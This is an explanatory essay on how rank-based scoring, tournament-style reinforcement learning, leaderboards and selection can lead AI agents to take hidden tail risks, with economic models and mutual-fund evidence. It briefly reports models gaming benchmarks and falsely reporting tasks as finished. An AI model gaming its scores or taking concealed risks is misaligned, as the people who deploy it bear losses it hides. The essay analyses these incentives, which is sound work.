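# Competitive incentives that push AI agents to take tail risks

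## Tail risk, relative rewards and how AI agents are scored

A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. Someone whose pay or position depends on beating rivals can have a reason to take one, because doing so usually brings a gain and only rarely the loss. Economists have studied this problem in fund managers and banks. AI agents are programs that choose and carry out actions over many steps with little supervision. The same problem may arise for them, since developers and customers often score them against one another.

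Suppose a steady strategy earns 5 every round, while a tail-risk strategy has a 90% chance of earning 6 and a 10% chance of losing 40. Over ten rounds, the tail-risk strategy earns 14 on average (54 in gains minus 40 in losses), compared with 50 for the steady strategy. Yet it has a 90% chance of finishing ahead in any single round. After six rounds, there is still a 53% chance that it has had no losses, and in that case it leads 36 to 30.

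The average of a strategy is what it would earn per round over a very long run. Its spread is how far single results tend to fall from that average: measured as a standard deviation, 13.8 for the tail-risk strategy and zero for the steady one. Spread alone does not make the tail-risk strategy look good. Consider its mirror image, a bet that loses 3.2 nine times in ten and otherwise wins 42.8. The average is again 1.4 and the spread again 13.8, but this is a lottery ticket, and the steady strategy beats it nine rounds in ten. The difference lies in the skew, the lopsidedness of results around the average. The tail-risk strategy has negative skew, with many results a little above its average and a few far below. (The lottery ticket has an appeal of its own to an agent on the point of failing. If only a gain of 30 this round can save it, the steady strategy is useless and the ticket offers one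 chance in ten. Taking a bad bet for that reason is gambling for resurrection.)

A tail risk is hidden when it does not appear in the record used to judge the agent. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how results turn into reward. An agent that receives its full result each round does better with the steady strategy. A convex reward rises more with good results than it falls with bad ones, so variation in results raises the average reward. For example, an agent might receive a bonus equal to whatever it earns above 5, with no deduction for earning less. It would then collect nothing with the steady strategy and an average of 0.9 a round with the tail-risk strategy.

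Limited liability has a similar effect because it sets a floor on what the decision-maker can lose, and others bear the rest. With the floor at zero, the tail-risk strategy is worth 5.4 a round to the decision-maker, more than the steady strategy's 5, while whoever covers its losses loses 4 a round on average. The decision-maker will prefer the tail-risk strategy as long as it bears less than 4 of the 40 loss. The test market for AI agents in *Diagon* (2026) has a floor of this kind. Language-model agents post contracts and bid for them, and the agent that posted a contract reviews the finished work before paying between half and all of the winning bid, so a contractor still collects half if its work proves worthless.

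Rewarding agents by rank can itself encourage tail risk. Relative performance means results measured against rivals or a benchmark, and a tournament is a contest in which reward depends on rank. If the two strategies meet in a tournament with a prize for the higher result, the tail-risk strategy wins nine rounds in ten. When it loses, it misses out on the same prize whether it finishes 1 behind or 45 behind. Economists have worked out in general when such prizes favour risk, in a field called contest theory.

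These cases stem from what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an investor, hands a task to an agent, such as a fund manager, whose interests differ from the principal's and whose choices the principal cannot fully observe. The principal therefore pays for results, which are an imperfect guide to the agent's choices. In a year without earthquakes, a manager who sells earthquake insurance can post the same profit as a manager with real insight. Risk-shifting occurs when the pay scheme leads the manager to change the riskiness of the portfolio at the investor's expense. The principal-agent problem can arise even if an AI agent doesn't want money, because its score plays the same role as the manager's pay. The principal may be the developer who trains the AI agent or the customer who deploys it.

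*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a simulated job market called AI-Work. No participant can see how skilled an agent is, and the platform matches agents to jobs by price and public reputation. Under flat fees, the agents earned money by winning jobs, regardless of the quality of their work. When the researchers tied pay to quality, the agents spent more of their time on training.

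### How an AI agent meets a relative score

Relative rewards can begin in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. In one widely used form, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model produces several answers to the same prompt, and each is rewarded relative to the others. An answer's reward is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The size of the gap still matters, so an answer far below the average receives a much lower reward than one just below it. The method came from DeepSeekMath, and DeepSeek later applied it at larger scale to its reasoning model R1, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts.

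Some newer methods base rewards only on how an agent's attempts rank against each other. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran knockout tournaments among an agent's attempts at travel planning and research tasks, and turned final places into rewards. In a group of eight, the best attempt gets 1, the worst gets 0 and the others are evenly spaced in between. The method then rescales the rewards within the group. This is far from winner-take-all, but the last-place attempt gets the same reward whether it was slightly worse than the rest or disastrous.

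They compared attempts side by side because the language model that served as judge tended to give good attempts nearly identical scores, between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1, and its scores for the same attempt varied about as much as its scores for different attempts. Comparison gave a clearer signal. On travel planning, the agent trained by tournament won 41.8% of its comparisons with a reference answer, while one trained with GRPO won 16.4%. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) also justifies its tournament on the grounds that relative judgments are steadier, and *Reasoning Arena* (2026) matches each new attempt at a reasoning problem against the current best, median and worst on a live leaderboard.

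Developers also compare finished or nearly finished models and release whichever does best. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers could test many private versions there and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Any rating from a limited number of votes depends partly on luck, and the highest of several ratings depends on it more than a typical one does. To measure this effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, a gap within the margin of error, and four other models ranked between them.

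That was in early 2025. The leaderboard now belongs to a company, Arena, which investors valued at $3.1 billion in October 2026. According to IT之家's report on the deal, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), AI developers had found that their models scored well by fitting the rules of tests, without having the abilities the tests were meant to measure. Arena has also begun to rank models on alignment. It checks, among other things, whether a model takes actions the user never requested or falsely reports a task as finished.

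A third route is to tell the agent to come first. The AI lab Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a contest in which language models trade with real money. In its late 2025 season, eight models each received $10,000 in each of four modes. One mode showed every model its rivals' balances and ranks in real time, according to 新浪网's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Lu's *Emergent Behaviors of Artificial Intelligences in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments* describes the goal in that mode as becoming number one rather than long-term growth. This is weak evidence of what the instructions contained, since Lu excluded the mode and analysed two others.

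An operator can also create a contest without telling the agents about it, by moving money or work to whichever agent leads. *ContestTrade* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divided a portfolio of Chinese shares among several research agents in proportion to each one's predicted Sharpe ratio, which is average return above a safe rate divided by the spread of returns. Each prediction was for five days ahead and was based on recent results and on marks from a panel of language models, which graded the agents' reasoning, evidence and awareness of risk. Agents with a predicted ratio of zero or less received no capital. The 2025 test was a simulation on past prices from January to June of that year. A Sharpe ratio penalises spread, but the tail-risk strategy's returns show none until its first loss.

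In AI-Work, agents compete for jobs. Chiu and colleagues found that when agents could hold many jobs at once, those with the best reputations took a disproportionate share. None of the simulated jobs could end in disaster, but if some could, two features of the reputation formula would matter. The formula gives recent jobs more weight, so an old failure counts for less over time. It also grades every job between 0 and 1, so a disastrous job can't score lower than a worthless one.

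Scores like these can act on agents through optimization or selection. Optimization changes one agent's behaviour step by step to raise its score, as training with GRPO does. Selection keeps the agents with the best records and drops the others, without changing any of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) compares training by gradient descent to the development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, customers and regulators to the forces that decide which organisms survive. It suggests that choosing AI systems by relative performance could favour traits such as aggression and risk-seeking, but this is a conjecture based on an analogy with what evolution may have done to people.

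In the running example, suppose we start with 100 agents, half on each strategy, and keep the 50 with the best results after one round. About 45 of the tail-risk agents will have earned 6, and they all stay, which leaves five places for steady agents. Although no agent has learned anything, the tail-risk strategy has gone from half the group to nine-tenths of it, and the group's expected earnings have dropped from 3.2 per agent per round to 1.76.

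### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting competition to push AI agents into tail risks rests on five premises.

1. The agent's reward depends on rank or has a floor.
2. Strategies with frequent small gains and rare large losses are within the agent's reach.
3. The record is too short, or the conditions it covers too mild, to show the loss.
4. Training or selection follows the score, and the unseen loss has no influence on either.
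5. Nothing outside the score stops the agent.

If all five premises hold, agents with a hidden tail risk will tend to outscore agents without one, and training or selection will produce more agents with such a risk. The agents need not want anything or know that the loss exists. The argument fails if any premise is false, and each premise can be true of one agent and false of another.

An agent's opportunities to take tail risks depend on its job. An agent that trades with borrowed money has many more ways to earn a little extra each day at the risk of a rare catastrophe than one that plans holidays. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months in which two fleets of language-model agents managed capital with leverage, which is borrowing that magnifies both gains and losses. Some of their positions ended in liquidation, where the exchange closes a position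 because losses have used up the money behind it. One setting of a control called the "posture slider" accounted for 62% of the liquidations.

How long a track record must be depends partly on how noisy the returns are. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) advises people who fund trading agents to treat a few good months as weak evidence, because a single year-long run was not enough to distinguish most of the models. The final gap between two runs of the same model, differing only in their random seed, was more than half the gap between the best and worst models. A record too noisy to show which agent has the higher average return gives even less information about a loss that comes once in ten years, and a longer record adds little if the years were calm.

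The fourth premise fails if the developer includes the loss in the score, for example by running each agent through a simulated crash and counting the result. The fifth fails if someone inspects the agent's positions, caps them, or makes its operator pay for the damage. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* recommends that the trading tool cap leverage based on how much prices have been moving, so that the limit doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

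## Why rewards based on rank favour risk

In a simple example, ten agents compete in each round for one prize, which goes to the highest result and is split equally in a tie. Each agent plays either the steady strategy, which always earns 5, or the tail-risk strategy, which earns 6 nine times in ten and loses 40 otherwise. We assume for now that the losses occur independently. If all ten play steady, they tie and each gets a tenth of the prize. If one agent switches to the tail-risk strategy, it wins the whole prize whenever it earns 6, so its expected share rises from 10% to 90%.

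The advantage shrinks as others switch, but it never goes away. The table shows how an agent's expected share of the prize depends on what its nine rivals do.

| Rivals on the tail-risk strategy | Expected share if steady | Expected share if tail-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 49.5% |
| 4 | under 0.01% | 20% |
| 9 | under 0.01% | 10% |

A steady agent wins only if every tail-risk rival loses 40 in the same round. With four such rivals, that happens on average once in 10,000 rounds. The tail-risk strategy is therefore better whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. Once all ten agents have switched, each still expects a tenth of the prize, but their average combined earnings have dropped from 50 a round to 14. The principal bears the whole loss, because it receives the earnings and pays the prize.

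### What an agent wants when it falls behind

Falling behind gives an agent a further reason to gamble. Suppose it trails by 10 with one round left and can take a bet that wins 10 or loses L, at odds that make the bet average zero. If p is the chance of winning, then 10p = L(1 − p), so p = L/(10 + L). The agent catches up 50% of the time with L = 10, 80% with L = 40, and 90% with L = 90. Risking a larger loss improves its chance of catching up, and an agent that cares only about rank has no reason to avoid that loss, since the size of a defeat doesn't matter to it.

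Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, modelled a full contest around this trade. Each player starts with some money, which rises and falls at random, and decides when to stop. A player who reaches zero is out, the player with the most money at the end wins the only prize, and nobody can see anyone else's holding. If all the others stopped immediately, the remaining player could gamble until it was either slightly ahead or bankrupt, and it would almost certainly win if it aimed for a small enough gain. With 100 to lose and a target gain of 1, the catch-up formula gives a 99% chance of winning. In equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, everyone therefore gambles for a while, even if the gamble loses money on average.

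The model also covers a player who starts behind. If the two players begin with 100 and 90 and the gamble is fair, the weaker player gambles until it has either 100 or nothing. It reaches 100 nine times in ten, and then plays as the stronger player does.

Counterintuitively, expected losses in Seel and Strack's model are largest when the gamble is only slightly unfavourable, because players keep at it for longer than they would a much worse one. With two players, the expected loss peaks at about 9% of the starting money.

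*Ranking games and gambling* (Anderson, 2011) describes a game in which two players start level and have 19 chances to stake one point on a fair coin toss, without seeing each other's results. A player who gets 6 points up stops, so nobody finishes higher than that, but a player who is well down keeps tossing. About 3% of players finish at least 9 down, and the worst possible result is 19 down. Anderson explains that a player's rank doesn't change when it extends a lead over its rivals or falls further behind them.

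### Long shots and rare large losses

Not every contest for rank rewards this kind of bet. The lottery ticket from the running example wins 42.8 one time in ten and has the same average as the tail-risk strategy. Against nine tail-risk agents, an agent holding the ticket wins about one round in ten, which is no better than it would do by joining them. Against 99, it still wins one round in ten, but would win only one in a hundred if it joined them. If the contest instead pays every agent that beats a benchmark of 5, the ticket earns the payment in 10% of rounds and the tail-risk strategy earns it in 90%, however many agents take part.

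A prize for one winner among many thus favours long shots, while a reward for usually beating a benchmark favours strategies that risk rare large losses. Both raise the spread of results, but the risk of a rare large loss is more likely to go unnoticed in a short record, because an agent exposed to it looks good most of the time, whereas an agent playing long shots usually looks bad.

Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) worked out the general pattern in *Winning ways*. In their model, contestants are equally able and care only about prizes. Each can choose any spread of results without penalty, as long as the average stays fixed and no result falls below zero. Without that floor, a contestant could keep improving its odds of winning by risking an ever larger loss, as in the catch-up formula.

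With ten contestants, an average result of 5 and a single winner, results in the solution range from 0 to 50, with a median of about 0.1, and only 23% exceed 5. If everyone except the worst performer gets an equal prize instead, no result exceeds 5.6, but 77% exceed 5 and the rest trail down towards zero. When all winners get the same prize, the skew is positive if fewer than half the contestants win and negative if more than half do. Penalising only last place therefore reduces the risk contestants take, but skews the remaining risk towards rare losses.

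Fang and colleagues also tested the theory on people, who used an on-screen tool to build the spread of results they wanted. Participants chose long shots when the prizes rose steeply towards the top, and gambles with rare losses when most of the difference in prizes was near the bottom. Some predicted effects were not statistically significant, but none was significant in the opposite direction. The experiment is useful because most earlier ones let people choose only how much risk to take, so their results couldn't be used to distinguish between the two kinds of gamble.

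Contests can favour one gamble over another even if nobody chooses anything. In Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, each player inherits a fixed gamble. Players meet in random groups, and only the winner of each group leaves offspring, which inherit its gamble. Consider three gambles from their examples, all of which average 1:

- a certain payment of 1
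- a frequent gain, which pays 1.5 two times in three and otherwise nothing
- a long shot, which pays 2.5 one time in three and otherwise 0.25

In groups of two, the frequent gain beats the certain payment two times in three, and the certain payment beats the long shot equally often. The long shot beats the frequent gain five times in nine, so none of the three beats both of the others. Selection in small groups can therefore favour a safe choice over a risky one, contrary to the common view that winner-take-all contests always produce risk-takers. In large groups somebody nearly always does very well, so the gamble with the best chance of the very highest results, here the long shot, takes over.

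Dekel and Scotchmer then put the whole population into one contest, with a single winner producing the next generation apart from occasional mutations. Suppose two gambles each pay 2 half the time, but otherwise the first pays 1 and the second pays nothing. The first is better, but selection barely favours it, because in a large population the winner will almost certainly have got 2, which both gambles pay equally often. By the same logic, picking only the best performer from a large field puts hardly any limit on how bad the unseen losses can be. Raising the loss in the tail-risk strategy from 40 to 400, for example, would make almost no difference to its success in such a contest.

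### Risk and effort

So far the contestants have chosen only how much risk to take. In many jobs they also choose how hard to work, and employers usually hold contests to encourage that effort. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) extends a standard model of promotion contests, in which a worker's output is effort plus luck, by letting workers also choose how widely their luck varies. Workers in the model have a reason to avoid effort but no such reason to avoid risk. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and make little effort.

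Effort has less effect on who wins when luck plays a larger part. Suppose two workers are level and each one's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One extra unit of output raises a worker's chance of winning from 50% to 76%. If the standard deviation is 10, the same unit raises it only to 53%, so the extra work is hardly worthwhile. This model concerns the amount of risk. The spread widens equally in both directions, so the model gives no reason to expect rare large losses in particular.

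More recent models give contestants a freer choice of risk, and their results are more favourable to steep prizes. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (2025) finds that giving the whole prize budget to the top performer produces the most effort for a wide variety of effort costs, even when contestants can influence the randomness in their own results. In *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026), each contestant can choose any probability distribution of results, including its average, at a cost that depends on the whole distribution. For a broad class of costs, more unequal prizes raise both the average and the riskiness of output.

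Whether a principal should accept that trade-off depends on which outcomes affect it. A company that runs a design contest and builds only the best entry can ignore the failures, so more spread helps it. An investor who has money with every fund manager in a contest bears all of their losses. The findings on effort also give no reason to accept the trade-off in the running example, where the agents can't raise their average by working harder and the tail-risk strategy lowers it.

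### When the leader gambles more

The catch-up formula suggests that agents who are behind will gamble and agents who are ahead will play safe, but several models predict different behaviour. Empirical researchers have often treated the formula's pattern as the defining sign of a tournament when testing whether trailing fund managers take more risk.

Two managers are competing on rank, with one ahead, and each can hold either a safe bond or the same risky stock. If they hold the same asset, the leader stays ahead, so the leader wants to match the trailing manager, who wants to be different. If the leader always held the bond, the trailing manager would buy the stock, and the leader would then do better to buy it too. Either manager would do worse by being predictable, so both choose partly at random. Anderson notes that in Taylor's 2003 two-period model of this kind, the leader is more likely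 to take the risk.

*Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which there are very many fund managers, each too small to affect the industry average. At the end of the year, investors allocate new money according to how far each fund is above or below that average, and the reward is convex. In the basic version, managers are risk-neutral, the stock and the bond have the same expected return, and nobody can borrow or bet on a fall in prices.

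Managers in this position want their results to differ from the average by as much as possible, in either direction. If the stock can rise or fall by 20%, a fund that has grown to 120 can gain or lose 24, while one that has shrunk to 80 can gain or lose only 16. Leaders hold the stock because it gives them the larger swing, and trailing managers hold the bond. The bond is also a gamble relative to the average, because a fund that holds it moves away from the average whenever the stock price changes. When Basak and Makarov made the managers sufficiently averse to risk, mid-year standing had almost no effect on their choices.

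The disagreement arises largely from different assumptions about which bets a trailing agent can make. The catch-up formula assumes that the agent can accept a large L in exchange for good odds, as a trader could by borrowing or selling insurance. A manager restricted to a stock and a bond cannot make such a bet. An AI agent with access to leverage is closer to the catch-up case than a mutual fund manager is.

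The number of rivals and the size of the lead also affect how much risk managers take. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2025) models several managers competing over several periods. All of them start at the maximum risk they can take, and all except the leader stay there to the end. The leader cuts its risk in the final period only if its lead is large enough. Trailing managers therefore end up taking more risk than the leader only because the leader has reduced its own.

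Some contestants are too far behind for gambling to help. Noe and Fang (2015), in *Skewing the odds*, study contests with several equal prizes in which contestants don't know how able their rivals are. When the gap in ability is wide enough, weak contestants choose strategies whose results vary little and never beat a strong contestant's. They can still win any prizes left over if there are few strong contestants. When weak contestants gamble, their lucky wins make the results a poorer guide to ability. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) argues that large prizes and long odds give weak contestants more reason to gamble, so a more competitive contest can be worse at finding the best candidate.

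### Losses that hit everyone at once

Comparing agents with one another helps principals separate skill from shared luck, such as a rising market that makes almost every fund manager look skilled. But it also removes shared losses from the evaluation, even if the agents caused them by all taking the same tail risk.

In a variant of the ten-agent contest, a single event, such as a market crash, triggers every loss. If all ten agents play the tail-risk strategy, they tie at 6 in ordinary rounds and at −40 in the crash. Each receives a tenth of the prize either way, even though together they lose 400 in the crash.

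A lone steady agent would win the entire prize in the crash and nothing otherwise. The crash comes one round in ten, so the agent expects a tenth of the prize, the same as it would get by joining its rivals. With twenty agents, playing steady against nineteen tail-risk rivals is worth twice as much as joining them, and in equilibrium eighteen agents play the tail-risk strategy and two play steady. A single large prize can therefore support a few steady agents, provided that they last until the crash.

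A reward for keeping pace with the group supports no steady agents. Suppose an agent loses its place whenever it finishes below the group's average. If all ten agents play the tail-risk strategy, none ever loses its place, because a crash lowers the average along with their own results. One steady agent among nine tail-risk agents would finish below the average in nine rounds out of ten.

In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005), then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), applied this kind of reasoning to the financial system. An IMF outline of the argument (2015) describes two worrying habits among investment managers. They take concealed tail risks, which make them look better than their peers most of the time, and they herd into the same investments to avoid falling behind. Herding can also push prices away from what the assets are worth.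 Rajan warned that financial firms' collective behaviour could increase the probability of some of the rare losses they were exposed to. In the contest above, the probability of a crash is fixed at one in ten, but in a real market it may rise as more agents make the same bet. Agents built on the same language model might also end up with the same exposure simply because they reason alike.

Banks can have a reason to fail together even if nobody ranks them. In "Too Many to Fail" (2007), Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer modelled a regulator that decides what to do once banks have failed. If one bank fails, the healthy ones can buy it, and its owners lose out. If many fail at once, there are too few healthy buyers, and the regulator finds it cheaper to rescue some or all of them. Knowing this, banks choose similar investments, which makes a joint failure more likely. The incentive is stronger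 for small banks, since a regulator would have little reason to rescue a small bank that failed alone.

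## Whether trailing mutual fund managers take more risk

Economists have tested these models mostly on mutual funds, which pool savers' money and invest it. Savers favour the funds near the top of last year's rankings, which puts fund managers in a tournament even though no rule sets one up. The company behind a fund usually charges a fixed percentage of its assets, so it earns more as the fund grows, and the manager's pay tends to rise with the fund's size and past results.

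*Mutual Fund Tournaments*, by Melton, Zorn and DeFusco, reports that Sirri and Tufano found in 1998 that funds with high returns relative to others drew disproportionately large inflows, while poor returns brought no matching penalty. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in US stock funds from 1999 to 2022. Inflows rose most sharply in the top fifth of each category, and funds in the top 5% grew by nearly 12% from new money over the following year. With that much growth, a $1 billion fund that charges 1% a year would collect about $1.2 million more in annual fees.

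The reward is therefore convex, and how much a fund gains from extra risk depends on its returns so far. Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated the relationship between returns and inflows for growth funds and growth-and-income funds from 1982 to 1992. The shape of this relationship gave some funds a reason to raise their risk late in the year and others a reason to lower it. Chevalier and Ellison compared the shares each fund held in September and December and found that funds had changed their risk in line with these incentives.

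Lee, Trzcinka and Venkatesan, in *Mutual Fund Risk-Shifting and Management Contracts*, cite a 2013 argument by Spiegel and Zhang that the relationship between performance and flows is a straight line, not convex, when properly estimated. If so, a fund loses as much money by doing badly as it gains by doing well, so more variable returns don't bring in more money on average. The shape of the relationship may also have changed over time. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* links a less convex relationship to less risk-shifting, and reports that before 2000, but not afterwards, poor performers took more risk towards the end of the year.

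### The test on 334 growth funds

*Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) is the best-known test, covering 334 growth-oriented US funds between 1976 and 1991. It found that funds with poor returns by mid-year increased their volatility (the standard deviation of their returns over time) more in the rest of the year than funds with good returns did. The effect grew stronger as the industry expanded and investors followed performance more closely.

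*Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry* (Jans and Otten, 2005) explains the method Brown and colleagues used and applies it to British funds. Each year, funds with above-median returns up to a cut-off month count as winners and the rest as losers. Each fund's volatility after the cut-off is divided by its volatility before it, and the ratio is labelled high or low. If early returns had no bearing on later risk, each of the four combinations of winner or loser and high or low ratio would contain a quarter of the funds. Brown and colleagues found more losers with high ratios and more winners with low ratios than this. They tried cut-offs from April to August, and July gave the most significant result.

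This test counts funds, so it can detect a tendency but doesn't measure how much risk anyone added. It also can't show which group changed its behaviour. If losers raise their volatility from 15% to 16% while winners stay at 15%, the ratios are 1.07 for losers and 1 for winners. If losers stay at 15% while winners cut theirs to 14%, the ratios are 1 and 0.93, which is the same gap. Brown and colleagues interpreted the gap as losers trying to catch up, but winners protecting a lead could equally explain it.

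### Disputes over how to measure risk

Half a year contains only six monthly returns. If returns are independent and follow a bell curve, a volatility estimate from six of them will typically be off by about 30%, compared with about 6% for an estimate from 125 daily returns. *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) repeated the test with daily returns for 230 US funds from 1985 to 1995, and the pattern disappeared.

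Busse attributed the earlier result to autocorrelation, the tendency of gains to follow gains and losses to follow losses from one day to the next. This makes monthly returns swing more widely than daily volatility would suggest, so a change in autocorrelation during the year can look like a change in risk. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker later found that autocorrelation distorts tests on monthly returns less than tests on daily ones, so daily data did not settle the question.

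Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified a different problem, which he called sorting bias. Ranking funds by return also tends to sort them by risk. Suppose half the funds happen to have a volatility of 20% in the first half of the year, the other half have 10%, and all of them return to 15% afterwards, with no manager responding to the rankings. In a rising market, the riskier funds will mostly be the winners, so the ratio of second-half to first-half volatility will be 0.75 for most winners and 1.5 for most losers. That looks like strong evidence that losers gamble. In a falling market, the riskier funds will mostly be the losers, and the pattern will reverse.

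After correcting for this bias, Schwarz still found that trailing managers increased their risk. This finding supports the original claim, but the correction casts doubt on much of the earlier evidence for and against it.

A fund's volatility can also change without any trading, if the shares it owns become more or less volatile. Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, used the holdings of 5,565 US stock funds between 1991 and 2010 to separate this effect from the effect of managers' trades. They calculated what each fund's volatility would have been if it had kept the same shares. Changes in that figure accounted for about 66% of the variation in how funds' volatility changed. The remainder reflects trading, and funds' returns in the first half of the year did not explain it.

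Shares that have done badly tend to become more volatile afterwards, so a losing fund can appear to gamble when it is only holding the same shares. Karoui and Meier found broadly similar results for 570 index funds, whose managers track a market index and so have no discretion to gamble. Even before they separated out trading by the managers, the effect in the actively managed funds was small. Moving down a tenth of the rankings went with an increase of 0.06 percentage points in the standard deviation of monthly returns. Winners raised their risk more than losers in the 1990s, but the reverse was true in the 2000s.

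The pattern is no more stable outside US growth funds. Melton and colleagues applied the original method to global and international funds from 1989 to 1997 and called the evidence "weak at best". Global funds showed the expected pattern only with an April cut-off, and the significant results for international growth funds showed the opposite. Melton and colleagues suggest that people buy these funds to spread their risks and so care less about rankings.

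Jans and Otten found no consistent effect in 422 British funds over the whole period from 1989 to 2003. Trailing funds raised their risk more than leading funds up to 1996, but leading funds raised theirs more from 1997. They suggest that leading managers learned from the 1996 study that trailing managers gamble, and began taking more risk to stay ahead, as in the models in which leaders gamble. The timing only weakly supports this, because much else changed after 1996, including a long fall in share prices from 2000.

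### Protecting a lead and keeping a job

Chen and colleagues tested their model on 58,419 annual records of US stock funds. In the model, only a leader with a large enough lead changes its behaviour. Using daily returns, they compared the top and bottom fifths of each category at the end of June with the funds in between. Over the rest of the year, the leaders cut their annualised volatility by 0.421 percentage points more than the middle group did, and the trailing funds cut theirs by 0.337 points more.

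The difference between leaders and trailing funds is less than a tenth of a percentage point, compared with an average fund volatility of 20%. The better evidence for the model is that leaders cut risk more when their lead was larger, by about 0.63 points for each extra percentage point of lead. In Chen and colleagues' example, a fund 10% ahead of the cut-off for the top fifth would cut its volatility by 6.31 points. Such leads are rare in their data. Half the leading funds were less than 1.53% ahead, and only one in twenty was more than 3.35% ahead. Leaders also cut risk more as the year went on, and the typical cut reached 0.821 points in December.

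Their model can't explain why trailing funds would reduce risk, since it assumes that coming last is no worse than coming second. A real manager who comes last may lose their job. Chevalier and Ellison (1998) showed in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* that the link between performance and dismissal can give young managers a reason to avoid risk. Younger managers took less of the risk specific to their chosen shares, and their portfolios were closer to the typical one.

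Fear of dismissal could also explain why results differ between periods. *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking* (Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele, 2008) argues that a top ranking is worth less after the market has fallen, because savers put little new money into any fund. More funds also close and more managers lose their jobs, so trailing managers have less reason to take risks.

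They tested this on US stock funds from 1980 to 2003, treating a year as bad if the market was down by the end of June. To isolate managers' decisions, they calculated how risky each fund's later holdings would have been if every stock had kept its first-half volatility. Trailing managers raised their risk more than leading managers in good years and less in bad ones. The effect was significant in the predicted direction in 17 of the 24 years and in the opposite direction in one. In bad years, the best-ranked managers raised their intended risk more than the worst-ranked did, and the difference was about 10.5% of the average fund's volatility.

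When Kempf and colleagues combined all the years, the two effects cancelled out and early rank appeared to have no influence. They suggest this explains the uneven results in the original US study, where the effect was missing from 1980 to 1985 and present from 1986 to 1991. The market was down by June more often in the earlier period of their data than in the later one.

Schwarz's findings seriously challenge this account. Sorting bias would also produce a reversal between rising and falling markets, and after he corrected for it, the extra risk that losers took did not depend on how the market had done. Kempf and colleagues' method removes changes in the volatility of the shares themselves, but it doesn't remove the tendency of managers who took unusually high risk early in the year to return to their normal level. Fear of dismissal probably restrains some trailing managers, but it is less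 certain that it reverses the pattern whenever the market falls.

### Bonus contracts and later performance

Most of these studies infer a manager's incentives from the flow of savers' money, but those incentives also depend on the manager's employment contract. Lee and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ma, Tang and Gómez, which found that the pay of more than 79% of US managers depended on their fund's performance against a benchmark. These contracts typically reward managers for beating the benchmark but don't penalize them for missing it, like the bonus on earnings above 5 in the running example.

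A manager who earns a bonus for beating a benchmark gains most from extra volatility when the fund is level with it. A manager who is far behind is unlikely to earn the bonus either way, and one who is far ahead has as much to lose from a swing as to gain. In a sample of 3,265 US funds, Lee and colleagues found that managers close to their benchmark at mid-year increased risk the most. Managers without performance-based contracts showed no such pattern. After the researchers accounted for distance from the benchmark, the incentive to attract savers' money no longer had a significant effect on risk-taking. As an exception to the general pattern, managers with extremely poor returns also took more risk, which resembles gambling for resurrection.

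A change in risk harms investors only if they get too little in return. In *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance*, Huang, Sialm and Zhang (2009) studied 2,335 US stock funds between 1980 and 2006 to see how funds performed after changing their risk. To measure that change, they calculated how volatile each fund's latest holdings would have been over the previous 36 months and subtracted the fund's actual volatility over the same months. Because both figures cover the same period, a general rise in market volatility does not affect the comparison.

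Funds that had increased their risk the most went on to earn 2.6% a year less than expected, given their exposure to common sources of return such as the overall market. Funds with stable risk fell short by only 0.7%. This could mean that risk-shifting benefits the fund company at investors' expense, or that less skilled managers change their funds' risk more often.

Huang and colleagues favour the first explanation because funds with higher fees, which gain more from new money, raised their risk more often and did worse afterwards. Among funds with above-median fees, 14.7% raised their volatility by more than 2.5 percentage points, and those funds then underperformed by 2.9% a year. Among funds with lower fees, the figures were 10.5% and 1.2%. However, high-fee funds might also have worse managers for what they charge, so the comparison doesn't fully rule out a lack of skill. Trading costs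 are an unlikely cause because the poor results were concentrated in funds that traded little. Using the same method, Lee and colleagues estimate that risk-shifting driven by managers' contracts costs US investors about $26 billion a year.

### Hedge funds and performance fees

Hedge funds face fewer restrictions than mutual funds, and their managers usually take a share of any profits. *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Gadgil and Andrews, 2024), a study from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, used confidential filings that large hedge funds must submit to regulators. The data cover 10,274 fund-years from 2013 to 2022. Both the worst and the best performers at mid-year increased their volatility relative to funds in the middle, and the worst increased it most.

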